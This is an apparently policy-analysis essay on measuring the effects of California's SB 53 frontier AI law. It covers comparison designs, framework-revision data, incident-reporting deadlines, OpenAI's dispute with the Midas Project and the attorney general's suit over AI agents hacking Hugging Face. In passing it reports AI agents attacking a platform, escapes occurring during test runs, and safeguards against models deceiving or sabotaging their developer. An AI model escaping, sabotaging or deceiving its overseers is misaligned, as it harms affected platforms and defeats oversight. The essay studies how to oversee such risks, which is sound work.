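Even an accurate measure can't show that a law caused a change unless we have some idea of what would have happened without the law. Hans Christensen and colleagues provide a good model in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). They studied a US law that, from 2010, made mine owners that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission include safety records in their financial reports. They compared those owners' mines with other companies' mines and found that the rule reduced injuries by about 13%. All three comparisons available for AI are weaker, because the United States has thousands of mines but only a handful of frontier AI developers.

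SB 53's fines and framework requirement apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so an evaluator could compare companies above and below that threshold. Suppose there were three on each side, and the three above improved most. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so chance alone would produce this result one time in 20, and no other ranking of these six would be stronger evidence. The larger companies also differ in money, staff and public scrutiny, which could explain the improvement, and few companies are likely to be close to the threshold.

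**States with and without a law.** A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's law also affects what people in Texas get. States without a frontier AI law have influenced developers too, for example when 15 of them demanded transparency from OpenAI. The effect of passing a law may also be small, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

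Zhu compared revisions of safety frameworks before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 began to require companies to publish a justification for material changes. The share of changes that companies did not clearly identify was 60% in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The figures give no sign that the requirement made revisions clearer, but they can't rule it out. Any before-and-after study of 2026 also has to separate the law's effect from the effects of the Hugging Face attack and of much more capable models.

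The next start date allows a narrower and better test. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require incident reports within 72 hours, while California has allowed 15 days. If developers then report about 12 days sooner, the new deadlines are a likely cause, provided that California doesn't shorten its own deadline at the same time. Officials would need to record 2026 reporting delays now for comparison.

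A regulator could also estimate how many escapes occur inside a company that does millions of test runs. It could plant 20 harmless simulated escapes at random times and count how many the staff noticed and reported. If staff reported 12 of the 20 (60%) and had also logged 30 real escapes, the true number of real escapes would be around 50. For this estimate to work, the simulated escapes must be as hard to spot as real ones, and staff must be unable to tell the two apart.

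### SB 53's first year

California's law has produced documents, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to publish a report with each new frontier model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's approach shows how much discretion this leaves companies. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objects that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The framework does go beyond the statute in one way, by promising a list of changes with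 each revision. But Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

The public knows much less about what developers have filed, because the filings are confidential. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, in February the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and gave only contact details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports on internal models, because a written record could later expose them. This deters them only if someone can compare the record with the facts.

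The first alleged breach came in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* called it the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging the company, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had no definitive test of that ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

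That defence became harder to use in July, when agents running on OpenAI's models operated independently for days. Outside experts told Nolan that the models also seemed to have reached the framework's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the experts but accepted that the wording was open to dispute. A court might also struggle to settle the dispute, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the legal meaning of a violation as unclear.

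No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December. California's main enforcement effort has been its suit against OpenAI under older laws. Before suing, Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

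Even after a subpoena, it is unclear how many serious incidents there were. The state complains that OpenAI supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages, and left detailed questions unanswered, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over more evidence, unless the two sides settle first.

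SB 53 has produced little public evidence for later policy, which is the role Ziosi and colleagues see for it. The most useful facts about the 2026 incidents came from a victim, developers' voluntary disclosures and the attorney general. Developers' largest visible shifts in attention, such as OpenAI's two-week halt to training, followed the attack, which the law did not require OpenAI to report. Officials may have learned more from confidential filings, and because the law made OpenAI publish a framework, the Midas Project had something to hold it to.

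The state's first anonymised summary of incident reports is due in January 2027. The total number of incidents would be almost impossible to interpret on its own, because a high count could reflect either better monitoring or greater danger. Readers could begin to distinguish the two if the summary also gave the number of test runs, the delay before each discovery and who noticed the incident first.
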